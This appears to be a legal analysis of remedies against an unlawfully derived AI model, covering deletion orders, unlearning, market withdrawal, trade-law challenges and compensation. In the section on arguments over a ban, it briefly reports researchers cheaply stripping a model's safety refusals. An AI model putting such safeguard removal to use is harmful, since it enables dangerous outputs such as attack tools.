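Disgorgement and recall would lead to different orders for the merged model. The tribunal found that the firm made the model unlawfully, which supports disgorgement, and hence deletion, even if the model is harmless in use. A recall would require evidence that the model was hurting people, and the firm might be able to end the recall with a software fix. State B might therefore prefer to call the order a recall, so State A's lawyers should make sure that the order refers to the model's origin.

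Lee also warns that deletion can harm companies that built products on a model without knowing its history, while the original wrongdoer loses little. This is a good reason to give the firm's customers time to switch, but a weaker one for letting them keep State A's weights.

### How many generations

None of the FTC phrases specifies how many generations of derivatives it covers, but a firm can easily produce a second generation by merging its merged model with another model, or by using its distilled model to train a smaller student model.

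Tracing State A's share down the chain, by multiplying the shares at each step, is a better rule than stopping after a fixed number of generations. A limit of two, for example, gives the firm a reason to create a third generation nearly identical to the first. If State A's model supplied half the training data for one student model, and that student supplied 40% of the data for the next, State A's share in the second student is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Fine-tuning and compression leave the share unchanged. Each equal merge with an unrelated model halves it, so three merges reduce a 50% share to 6.25%.

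The order can then set a threshold. At 10%, a model would remain covered through three successive equal merges but not a fourth. The figure is a matter of judgement. A share of the training data is only a rough measure of value, since a model can learn more from a few excellent examples than from many mediocre ones, but it is much easier to calculate than lost earnings. A sensible compromise would treat the share as decisive unless one side persuades an expert that it is badly misleading. The firm should have to prove the share from its own records, and a model without adequate records should count as covered.

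The threshold also needs an exception for recoverable weights. Someone who has the other parent may still be able to recover State A's weights from a merged model in which they have only a 5% share. Recovery becomes less precise as the share falls, because it multiplies any rounding error in the merged weights by 1/α, which is 2 for an equal merge and 20 for a 5% share.

### Removing an influence and keeping the model

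State B may propose that the firm keep its model and remove only what came from State A, which engineers call machine unlearning. The most reliable method is to retrain from scratch without the forbidden data, but for a large model that can cost almost as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights, for example by training the model to do worse on the forbidden examples while preserving its performance on others.

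Approximate unlearning is a serious alternative to deletion only for the distilled model. The fine-tuned copy consists almost entirely of State A's weights, so removing their influence would leave practically nothing. Removing their influence from the merged model usually amounts to recovering the other parent model.

Wilf-Townsend's article reports that current methods for removing information from a trained model do so imperfectly and tend to damage the model's other abilities. MUSE, a 2024 set of tests for language models that the article cites, found that these methods generally failed to prevent leaks of private data.

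Even successful unlearning is hard to verify. The ideal check would compare the altered model with one retrained without State A's data, but anyone able to retrain the model that way would not need the altered one. A verifier can instead prompt the altered model and look for traces of that data. If a trace appears in one answer out of 100,000, a verifier who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of seeing none, since (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

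The information may also remain in the weights after it stops appearing in the model's answers. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and later compression can reverse the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.309 and the firm then rounds every weight to the nearest 0.05, both values become 0.30. The compressed model may then behave as if the unlearning had never happened. A little further training can have a similar effect.

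State A wants the firm to remove a general ability, such as programming skill, which the distilled model could also have learned from other material. The owner of a private document can test whether a model repeats it, but no set of test questions can show which source an ability came from. An order should therefore accept unlearning only if the firm retrains from a version saved before the model was trained on State A's data and opens the training records to inspection. Anything less should count as a restriction on use, which the firm could undo for as long as it has the file.

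### Which other files

The finished derivatives take up 2.1 TB, but the files left over from making them may take up far more. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight (the optimizer state), which allow training to resume where it stopped. Engineers often save these in a checkpoint, together with a more precise copy of each weight. At four bytes for each of the three numbers, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 TB. If the firm fine-tuned all of State A's weights and saved 20 checkpoints, the checkpoints would take up 240 TB. An order that covered only the final model would let the firm keep 20 slightly earlier versions of it.

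Compressed versions are easy to overlook because they have different hashes and often different file names. Copies in the accelerators' memory also matter. A storage company may hold backups on a schedule that nobody at the firm has reviewed for years.

Some files do not contain State A's weights but can be combined with other files to recover those weights or a model derived from them. For instance, the firm can use a low-rank add-on to restore the fine-tuned model if it gets the original again. It can also recover State A's weights from a file listing the differences between the merged model and its other parent, if it knows the proportions of the merge. The order should therefore cover any file from which someone could recover the forbidden weights, alone or together with other files, including encrypted copies and copies split into pieces.

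Saved outputs are the most important item a drafter might leave out. The firm made the distilled model by training on answers it collected from State A's model. If it keeps those answers, it can delete the distilled model, wait for the inspectors to leave and train another.

Suppose the firm saved 100 billion tokens, which would take up 0.4 TB at about four bytes of text each. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so retraining a 100-billion-parameter student would take 6 × 100 billion × 100 billion = 6 × 10²² operations. If each of the 10,000 accelerators sustains 500 trillion operations a second, the run would last 12,000 seconds, or three hours and 20 minutes. This assumes that the firm starts from a general-purpose model it lawfully owns. Even if the real run took ten times as long, the firm would have its model back within a day and a half.

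The order should also cover translated, paraphrased and filtered versions of the answers, because a student model can learn from them almost as well as from the originals. The case for deleting questions that the firm wrote itself is weaker, because they contain nothing of State A's and are of little use for distillation without access to a strong model that can answer them. State A could still ask for their destruction as a guarantee against repetition.

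The firm should keep its training logs, access records, lists of recipients, and the hashes of the deleted files, because a verifier needs them. If the firm wipes these records along with the weights, it destroys the best evidence of where other copies went.

### Other holders, deadlines and proof

Contractors, cloud companies and customers may also hold copies. The Rite Aid order required the chain to tell third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it, but the order did not bind those third parties. Wilf-Townsend notes the same weakness with open weights, since an order to Meta to delete its Llama model would not reach the copies that millions of other people have. Unlike an American court, State B can legislate for everyone on its territory. For holders abroad, it can only make the firm send them a demand and pass on their replies.

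Companies sometimes delete models under public pressure, without an order. In 2014, OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an American AI company. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in 2026, Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the regulators had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

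PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC on 7 April. Nine days later, the company sent its statement about the models to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress. A deletion order should require the company to send one certificate, covering both data and models, to an authority that can punish a false statement.

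Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. An oath gives one identifiable person a reason to check, but it cannot reveal a copy that the person doesn't know about. After the false deletion assurances in the Cambridge Analytica affair, State A would have good reason to want inspections too.

A deletion order should require inspection before deletion as well as after it. Once the files are gone, nobody can check whether the firm described them correctly, and the verifier can no longer record the hashes and other traits that would identify a missing copy. The order should therefore require the firm to stop using the models at once, list its files within days, and delete them only after the verifier has examined them, rather than set one short deadline for everything. Deleting backups can reasonably take longer.

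State A and the firm will also disagree about who may inspect the firm's systems. The firm will not want State A's engineers examining its other models, and State A will not want more people in State B to see its weights. The obvious solution is an independent verifier who is accepted by both states and bound to secrecy.

### A sample clause

The following clause is for the tribunal's order to State B in the invented case. It assumes that State A's model supplied well over a tenth of the distilled model's training data. The periods and the one-tenth threshold are illustrative.

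1. State B shall ensure that the firm deletes the fine-tuned copy, the merged model and every unreleased checkpoint of the distilled model, which Annex 1 identifies by name and hash.
2. The duty to delete extends to any other model in which State A's model has a share of at least one tenth, through any number of generations. The share is the proportion of the weights in a merge, or of the training tokens in distillation, multiplied along the chain. The firm bears the burden of proving a lower share. Either state may ask the verifier to depart from this measure if it seriously misstates the contribution of State A's model.
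3. The duty also extends to checkpoints, optimizer states, compressed versions, adapters, running copies and backups of these models, to outputs of State A's model or of these models that the firm holds for training, including altered versions, and to any file from which a person could recover State A's weights, alone or with other files.
4. From the date of this order, the firm shall not use, copy, transfer or train on any of this material, except to comply with the order. It shall also stop using and distributing the published version of the distilled model.
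5. Within 14 days, the firm shall give the verifier a list of all covered files, their locations, and every person to whom it has supplied them. It shall preserve its training logs and access records for ten years.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the list, the verifier shall examine the files and record their hashes and other identifying traits. Under the verifier's supervision, the firm may recover the other parent of the merged model.
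7. The firm shall delete all covered files within 14 days after the examination ends, and all backups within 90 days after it ends.
8. State B shall require every other holder on its territory to do the same. The firm shall send a written demand for deletion to each holder elsewhere to whom it supplied covered files, and shall give the replies to the verifier.
9. The firm's chief executive and its head of engineering shall each certify the deletion under oath to State B's regulator, with a copy to the verifier. The certificate shall cover models, data and backups, and shall describe the searches behind it.
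10. For five years, the verifier may inspect the firm's storage, accelerators and training records at 48 hours' notice, and may interview its staff. The verifier shall report the results to both states but shall not disclose the weights of any model.

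## Withdrawing a model from markets

The sample clause would make State B's firm stop distributing its distilled model, but people in other countries may already have copies. State A can still make the model harder to rent, buy and download. It can ask for withdrawal as part of State B's reparation, or restrict the model in its own territory under domestic law. Acting alone is quicker, but State A then has to respect its trade commitments.

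### Where a model can be cut off

| Point of control | Who controls it | What use survives |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Apple, Google and other store owners | Installed apps and the developer's website |
| Developer's paid interface | The developer | Copies on other companies' servers, and access through resellers |
| Cloud hosts | The cloud companies | Hosts in other countries, and users' own machines |
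| Download sites | The site owners | Copies already downloaded, and new uploads elsewhere |
| Government purchasing | Legislatures and agencies | Private use |
| Imports of products containing the model | Customs authorities | Downloads, and products already sold |

The developer's paid online interface for other companies' software matters most when the weights are secret. If the developer then blocks a country, people there can reach the model only through a reseller who hides their location. Once the weights are public, the developer is one of many suppliers. For example, Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release in January 2025.

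Model download sites fall under different jurisdictions. Hugging Face, the largest, is American, while ModelScope belongs to Alibaba, a Chinese company, so an American order could remove a model from Hugging Face but leave it on ModelScope. A site can use hashes to block exact copies of a model, but not compressed versions.

### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot app was unavailable in South Korean app stores for 72 days in 2025. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that the app left the local Apple and Google stores on the evening of 15 February. Some accounts say the Personal Information Protection Commission, the regulator in the Alipay case, suspended the app, but an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the withdrawal voluntary.

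The legal ground was data protection. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* (2025).

DeepSeek's withdrawal in South Korea stopped only new downloads of the app. AI Apps' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that existing users could keep using it, and ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes that the website still worked. DeepSeek's weights also stayed online, so a Korean company could still run the model on its own servers during the suspension.

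The commission told DeepSeek to stop the unlawful transfers, delete the data it had sent abroad, publish a privacy policy in Korean, appoint a local representative and accept follow-up audits. IAPP's article calls these terms a corrective order, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls them recommendations and reports that DeepSeek had accepted only some of them when downloads resumed on 28 April. By then, users could refuse to have their data sent to China and the United States, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*.

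Italy had acted two weeks before South Korea, also over privacy. On 30 January 2025, its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order took effect immediately and set no date for the app's return, which in practice depended on DeepSeek satisfying the authority about how it handled data. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* describes the measure as a nationwide ban, but notes that software is hard to ban because virtual private networks can disguise a user's location.

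Neither regulator objected to how DeepSeek had made its model, so the company could address the complaints by changing its data practices. That would not be enough for State B's firm, because its model would remain an unlawful derivative until State A licensed it or the firm retrained it without State A's data.

### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". On the same condition, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the Union.

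The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall aims to get back, switch off or disable products that users already have. A provider can withdraw weights by taking down its own files, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

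Unlawful derivation is not a ground for action under Article 93. State A would have to find another violation, such as a missing copyright policy or a misleading summary of the training data under Article 53. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from several of the Act's duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

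The example's distilled model could easily fall below that line. Suppose the firm started from a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that training took 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Distillation on 100 billion tokens adds only 1% to that. The Commission can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, but it would need evidence of the model's capabilities or reach.

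The Commission may soon find it easier to inspect a suspected derivative. Draft procedural rules would give it access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

### Import bans

Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 fits State A's complaint better because it covers stolen trade secrets. A company, rather than a state, normally brings the case before the International Trade Commission (ITC), a US agency that can order customs officers to stop goods at the border. In a trade-secret case, the company must show an unfair act, the import or sale of articles connected to that act, and actual or threatened substantial injury to an American industry.

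The theft can take place abroad. In *TianRui* (2011), a US appeals court upheld the exclusion of railway wheels that a Chinese company had made using a secret process misappropriated in China from an American company. But in *ClearCorrect* (2015), the same court held that the "articles" the ITC can exclude are material things. That case concerned digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, where a company used them to make dental aligners. The ITC therefore cannot exclude weights sent over the internet, but customs officers can stop a robot or phone with the model installed.

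An ordinary exclusion order covers only the companies named in the case. If State B's firm is the only one named, another manufacturer can still ship phones containing the model. A general exclusion order covers everyone's goods, but the complainant must show that it is needed to prevent evasion, or that violations are widespread and their source is hard to identify. Anonymous downloads might provide that evidence. The ITC must also consider the public interest, and the president has 60 days to disapprove an order.

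An exclusion order can protect customers by giving them time to replace the banned product. In February 2021 the ITC barred SK Innovation's electric-car batteries from the United States for ten years over trade secrets taken from LG, a rival Korean battery maker. It let SK keep importing components for Ford's vehicles for four years and Volkswagen's for two, so that both carmakers could find other suppliers. SK and LG settled two months later. State A could give similar grace periods to businesses that had built the distilled model into their products.

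### Purchasing bans

A government can refuse to buy a model much more easily than it can ban private use. Congress took this approach for defence in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA. The law gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and certain related companies. It also bars defence contractors from using that AI to perform their contracts. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case, for example for research, security testing or mission-critical work.

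The law treats other Chinese developers more leniently. The secretary had to consider excluding their AI if it poses a risk to national security, but the law bars contractors from using it only if the secretary issues guidance to that effect. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes all these developers' models as already covered, but the statute does not go that far. The firm is right that the ban on "successor" AI raises difficult questions. The statute does not define the word. DeepSeek's next model is presumably a successor, but an American company's fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek's weights may not be.

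Bans that depend on official lists can also fail in court. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) tells contracting officers not to rely on a Pentagon list to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, because of a court order.

An exclusion order can affect suppliers within days. In September 2025 the US director of national intelligence barred intelligence agencies from buying or using products from Acronis, a Swiss software company, and required them to remove any they had. Three days later the government's central purchasing agency announced that it had delisted the products, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). The order also covers affiliates that trade under other names, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the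 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) notes.

A ban based on corporate ties works less well for open weights, because the company selling a derivative may have no connection to the original developer. State A should base its own purchasing ban on the model's origin and require suppliers to declare which models their products contain.

### What removal would cost users

A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) has the best available evidence on what American companies would lose without Chinese open models. The committees' Republican chairs published it on 20 November. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

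The chairs studied three companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

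DoorDash's estimates weaken the comparison with Huawei. A carrier has to send engineers to every radio mast, while a company can often switch models by changing a few settings and testing the results. DoorDash was under investigation and had reason to play down its dependence, but even its six-month estimate is much shorter than the years the Huawei programme took. The lasting disadvantage would be the replacement's higher price or lower quality. The chairs themselves conclude that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together.

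Finding the models would be harder than replacing them. The third company, Anysphere, built the Composer 2 model in its Cursor coding tool on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairs want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairs' report attributes 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository to Chinese models. But regulators cannot tell from a download count who still uses a model or what they have built from it.

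Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. A rule against buying from one of these developers would therefore have cost it no revenue from either company, and both could have kept using its models. Withdrawal ends official support, including bug fixes and newer versions, so a company that keeps its old copy gradually falls behind competitors. But many users of open models can make their own improvements or use someone else's.

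### The arguments over a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that leaving a stolen model on sale rewards the theft, and they also point to lost business. Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to a US commission on China that free Chinese models are good enough for many purposes and undercut the market for American AI services. A ban could win back some customers even if determined users kept their copies.

Security is a separate argument for withdrawing a model. The House report warns that Zhipu's newest open model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. These risks are a good reason to keep such a model off sensitive systems, whoever made it, but a weaker reason for a national ban, because attackers would ignore it.

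Opponents emphasise cost. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says open models lower AI costs across many industries, Dille reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, also warns of higher costs for American companies and consumers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that win on price, according to Fedasiuk. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so Huang has an interest in their continued use.

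A ban on open weights would also be very hard to enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that Washington could bar Chinese models from government purchasing, but that banning them outright was ultimately impossible.

The US government has so far chosen narrower measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of technical defences, purchasing limits and support for American competitors, with no blanket ban as of October. Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

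These general objections are weaker against State A's request, which concerns one model that a competent body has already found unlawful. Users could switch to other open models, including others from State B. The enforcement problem remains, which is a reason to target businesses that sell, host or supply the model rather than ban possession of it.

### How a trade-law challenge would run

If both states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), State B could challenge State A's ban there. It would first request consultations and, if those did not settle the dispute within 60 days, ask for a panel. The panel would examine whether the ban broke a trade commitment and then whether an exception excused it.

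Which trade agreement applies depends on what State A has banned. Robots and phones are goods, and Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids import bans on goods. Paid access and cloud hosting are services, and a state has market-access obligations for services only in the sectors it has listed. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a ban on online betting amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. No panel has decided whether a free download of weights is a good or a service.

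Purchasing bans are the safest option for State A. The main market-access and non-discrimination rules do not apply to what governments buy for their own use. A separate agreement opens government purchasing only among its signatories, and China is not one of them. A rule forbidding contractors to use the model in unrelated private work would be easier to challenge.

State B would also allege discrimination if State A banned a model from State B's firm but allowed similar derivatives from other countries. State A should therefore apply the ban to every model unlawfully derived from its own, wherever the maker is based.

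If the panel found a breach of WTO rules, State A could invoke the general exception for measures necessary to enforce domestic laws that comply with those rules, including laws against deceptive practices. State A could not rely on the treaty obligation that State B broke, because the Appellate Body held in *Mexico – Taxes on Soft Drinks* (2006) that this exception does not cover measures to make another state honour its international obligations. State A would need to rely on its own trade-secret or fraud law and use the finding as evidence.

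State A would also have to show that the ban was necessary. Panels consider how much a measure contributes to its aim and whether a less restrictive one would work. Open publication weakens State A's case because a ban on downloads contributes little when copies are widely available. A ban on commercial hosting is easier to defend. State A must also treat domestic and foreign firms similarly. The United States barred foreign companies from selling bets remotely, and it lost part of the gambling case because it failed to show that its horse-racing law barred domestic companies too.

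State A's other defence is the security exception in Article XXI of GATT, which has a counterpart for services. It allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The list also covers military supplies, which would help State A defend a ban limited to defence systems.

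A panel first interpreted the security exception in 2019, ruling for Russia in Ukraine's challenge to Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, but that in an emergency Russia had wide discretion over its response, provided that it acted in good faith and the measures had a plausible connection to its security. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because the tensions over excess steel production were not serious enough to count as an emergency. The United States maintains that each state alone can judge its security needs.

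Under the 2019 reasoning, State A's commercial loss would not be an emergency, because political and economic disputes qualify only if they raise defence, military or public-order interests. State A would have a better case if its relations with State B were already close to conflict and the model could help attackers break into power grids or banks.

Even a win might not help State B much. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because it has no judges, so a losing state can appeal and leave the case unresolved, unless both sides have agreed to a substitute appeal process. If State A kept the ban after a final ruling, the WTO could authorise State B to take retaliatory trade measures, but WTO remedies would still not cover the firm's past losses.

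### The published model in the example

The distilled model takes up 0.1 TB, or 800 billion bits, so anyone with a connection that carries 1 billion bits a second can download it in about 13 minutes. It needs one accelerator, which costs about $26,000 a year to rent at an assumed $3 an hour. A small company can afford that without help from State B's firm.

Suppose 5,000 people downloaded the weights before the finding. If 99.9% of them deleted their copies when asked, five people would still have the weights, and any of them could put the model back online.

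State A should therefore concentrate on commercial use. State B can make the firm close its paid interface, remove its apps and official files, and stop releasing updates. State A can order cloud companies and download sites on its territory to drop the model, keep it out of government contracts, and stop imports of devices that contain it. Based on DoorDash's estimate, businesses that have built the model into larger systems could reasonably have a six-month grace period, and others could have 30 days. Large companies would probably comply because their auditors and customers would ask about it. Hobbyists, criminals and users in other countries could keep using the model.

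State A must also decide how long its ban will last. In trade-secret cases, the ITC generally bases the period on how long the wrongdoer would have needed to develop the same technology honestly. If State B's firm could have built a comparable model in a year, the same approach would give a one-year import ban. State B's own duty to keep the official files offline could last longer, until the expiry of the obligation that the firm's distribution breached.

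## Calculating compensation

Taking a model off the market can limit State A's future losses, but State A still has to claim compensation for past losses. Article 36 covers financial losses, including proven lost profits, only to the extent that restitution has not repaired them. Deleting the models can therefore reduce what State B owes.

State A can claim compensation for its companies' losses as well as its own. For example, if a private developer made the original model, State A can claim that developer's lost sales.

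State A has to link each loss to the breach. The International Court of Justice (2018) requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", while other tribunals ask whether the loss was foreseeable or proximate. The choice of formula may matter little. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) cites a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia, which concluded that it often makes no difference to the result. The claimant normally has to prove the facts it relies on, but the Court can relax this rule when the other side is better placed to establish them. State A should ask the Court to do so, because the firm holds the sales records and usage logs.

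### Why the firm's profits are not the measure

Compensation repays a loss. Unlike the fines in data-protection cases, it does not punish, and it does not automatically include the wrongdoer's earnings. If the firm made $500 million from customers whom State A would never have served, State A lost no sales to the firm. Conversely, because the firm gave its distilled model away, it may have earned nothing from the downloads while taking many customers from State A.

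State A can still use the firm's earnings as evidence of the sales State A lost. It can also argue that the firm took something that normally has a price, so State A lost the fee it could have charged. *Chorzów* offers some support for this argument, because the judgment allows a payment equal to the value of restitution when restitution is impossible. A treaty could go further and require the responsible state to hand over the profits.

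### Four possible measures

Lost profits fit Article 36 best but are hard to prove. The International Law Commission notes that tribunals have been reluctant to award speculative profits and usually want contracts or a well-established history of dealings. In the *Asian Agricultural Products* arbitration, the tribunal denied lost profits to a new business because it had no record of earnings. A government laboratory that had never sold access to its model would have the same problem. The most common exaggeration is to count every customer of the copier as a lost customer of the original, although some would have picked another model or bought nothing. The claimant also has to subtract the cost of serving the customers it lost.

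Future profits add another uncertainty. The discounted cash flow method adds up the profits expected in each year *t* after dividing each by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is an annual rate that reflects risk and the delay in receiving the money. Profits of $10 million a year for ten years are worth about $67 million today at 8%, but $42 million at 20%. If a better model would have replaced State A's after three years, the figure at 8% falls to $26 million. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, warns against treating this method as the general approach, since it is mainly used in disputes between investors and states.

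A reasonable licence fee is the price that a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on. The best evidence is what other buyers paid for similar rights, but developers rarely sell copies of their most valuable weights. A fee can be too high if the comparable deals included updates and technical support, or if it covers years of use that deletion will prevent. State B would also object that State A lost no fee because it would have refused to sell at any price. That seems a poor reason to let the firm use the weights without paying, but the International Court of Justice has not had to decide the point. *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (Paparinskis, 2024) reports that the Court made only one compensation award in the twentieth century and had dealt with compensation in three more cases since 2001.

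In the *Corfu Channel* case, the one early award, Britain recovered £700,087, the cost of replacing a destroyer that was a total loss. Development cost would be a fair measure if State A had likewise lost its model, but State A still has it. State A spent the development money before the breach and would have spent it anyway, so the firm's saving is a gain to the firm rather than a loss to State A. Training records, chip bills and payrolls can establish the development cost, but the figure may include failed experiments that a later developer would avoid. It is best used as a check on the licence fee, because a buyer who could build an equivalent model for $300 million would seldom pay more than that for a licence.

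Response costs are the easiest to document. They include investigators' fees and the cost of replacing stolen passwords and tracing copies. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada said it claimed only costs that were reasonable, proximately caused by the crash, and calculable with reasonable certainty. The two governments settled for 3 million Canadian dollars, about half the claim. State A would overstate its response costs if it included its security staff's ordinary salaries or improvements it needed anyway.

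### What the International Court of Justice has awarded

The 2018 judgment concerned a wetland on the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, where Nicaragua had sent troops and dug channels. The Court had already ruled that the land belonged to Costa Rica. Costa Rica claimed $6.7 million plus interest. Nicaragua accepted that it owed at most $188,504.

Costa Rica and Nicaragua were furthest apart on the damage to nature. Nicaragua had removed nearly 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares. Costa Rica asked for $2.88 million, based partly on studies of ecosystems in other countries and on a recovery period of 50 years. Nicaragua proposed between $27,034 and $34,987, based on what Costa Rica pays landowners to protect habitat. The judges accepted neither method. They started from an alternative Nicaraguan estimate of $84,296, found that it undervalued biodiversity, carbon storage and raw materials,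 and awarded $120,000 for the lost benefits of the wetland as a whole, without showing how they calculated the increase.

The judges were much stricter about expenses. Costa Rica claimed $37,585.60 for surveillance flights in late 2010 and received $5,843.20. The judges removed insurance and the cost of flying journalists, and corrected one flight from the 11.6 hours Costa Rica had recorded to the 4.6 in the log. They refused $17,600 for satellite images because the invoices did not identify the area photographed. They also refused $3.1 million for staffing two police posts, which served general border security. They held that a state can recover officials' salaries only if these are temporary and extraordinary.

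DIPublico puts the final award, with interest, at $378,890.59, about 5% of the claim. Nicaragua paid in full on 8 March 2018, before the deadline, according to ESCR-Net's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*.

The International Court of Justice dealt with far greater losses in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022). It had ruled in 2005 that Uganda violated international law during a war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congo sought $11 billion, and the Court awarded $325 million, about 3% of that. The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022) reports that hundreds of thousands of people are believed to have died, but that Congo failed to prove Uganda's direct responsibility for more than 15,000 of the deaths.

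The judges awarded a global sum, setting one figure for each broad type of damage instead of valuing each injury or building separately. The Independent (Uganda)'s *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in DRC case* lists $225 million for damage to persons, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Uganda had to pay in five annual instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026, with 6% annual interest on late payments.

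Both awards are somewhat encouraging for State A, because the Court granted compensation even though the amount was uncertain. However, it awarded far less than was claimed. State A would benefit from keeping invoices that name the incident and hiring outside investigators, since a tribunal is unlikely to compensate it for staff who were already on its payroll.

The law may become more precise. The International Law Commission took up compensation as a separate topic in 2025 and received a first report in 2026, but its guide still lists the topic as work in progress. Paparinskis, who leads the work, notes that the Congo judgment left open whether a tribunal should consider the economic condition of the paying state. Oyarzábal supports a safeguard against crippling awards, which could matter a great deal if State B were poor.

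### Motorola's case against Hytera

American courts have valued something closer to a stolen model. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three engineers from its American rival Motorola. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, the engineers had downloaded thousands of Motorola's files before leaving, including source code. Hytera used the files to build radios that were functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's.

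A jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million in 2020, which the trial court cut to $543.7 million. In July 2024 an appeals court upheld $407.4 million of the reduced award for the theft of trade secrets. Urgent Communications' *Federal appeals court reduces Hytera payment to Motorola Solutions, permanent-injunction consideration* divides that sum into $135.8 million in compensatory damages and $271.6 million in punitive damages. The appeals court told the trial court to recalculate the remaining $136.3 million, awarded for copyright infringement, because it included foreign sales. IP Update's *Message Received* (2024) explains that damages for trade secrets could include those sales.

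State A could not expect an equally generous formula. An international tribunal would award no punitive damages, which make up two-thirds of the $407.4 million award. American law also lets the owner of a trade secret recover the copier's profits. Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* says that once the owner proves the sales and profits that the theft caused, the copier must show which part came from something else. It also says that an owner can present conflicting calculations at trial and recover under whichever gives the highest award. State A could also plead its measures of compensation as alternatives.

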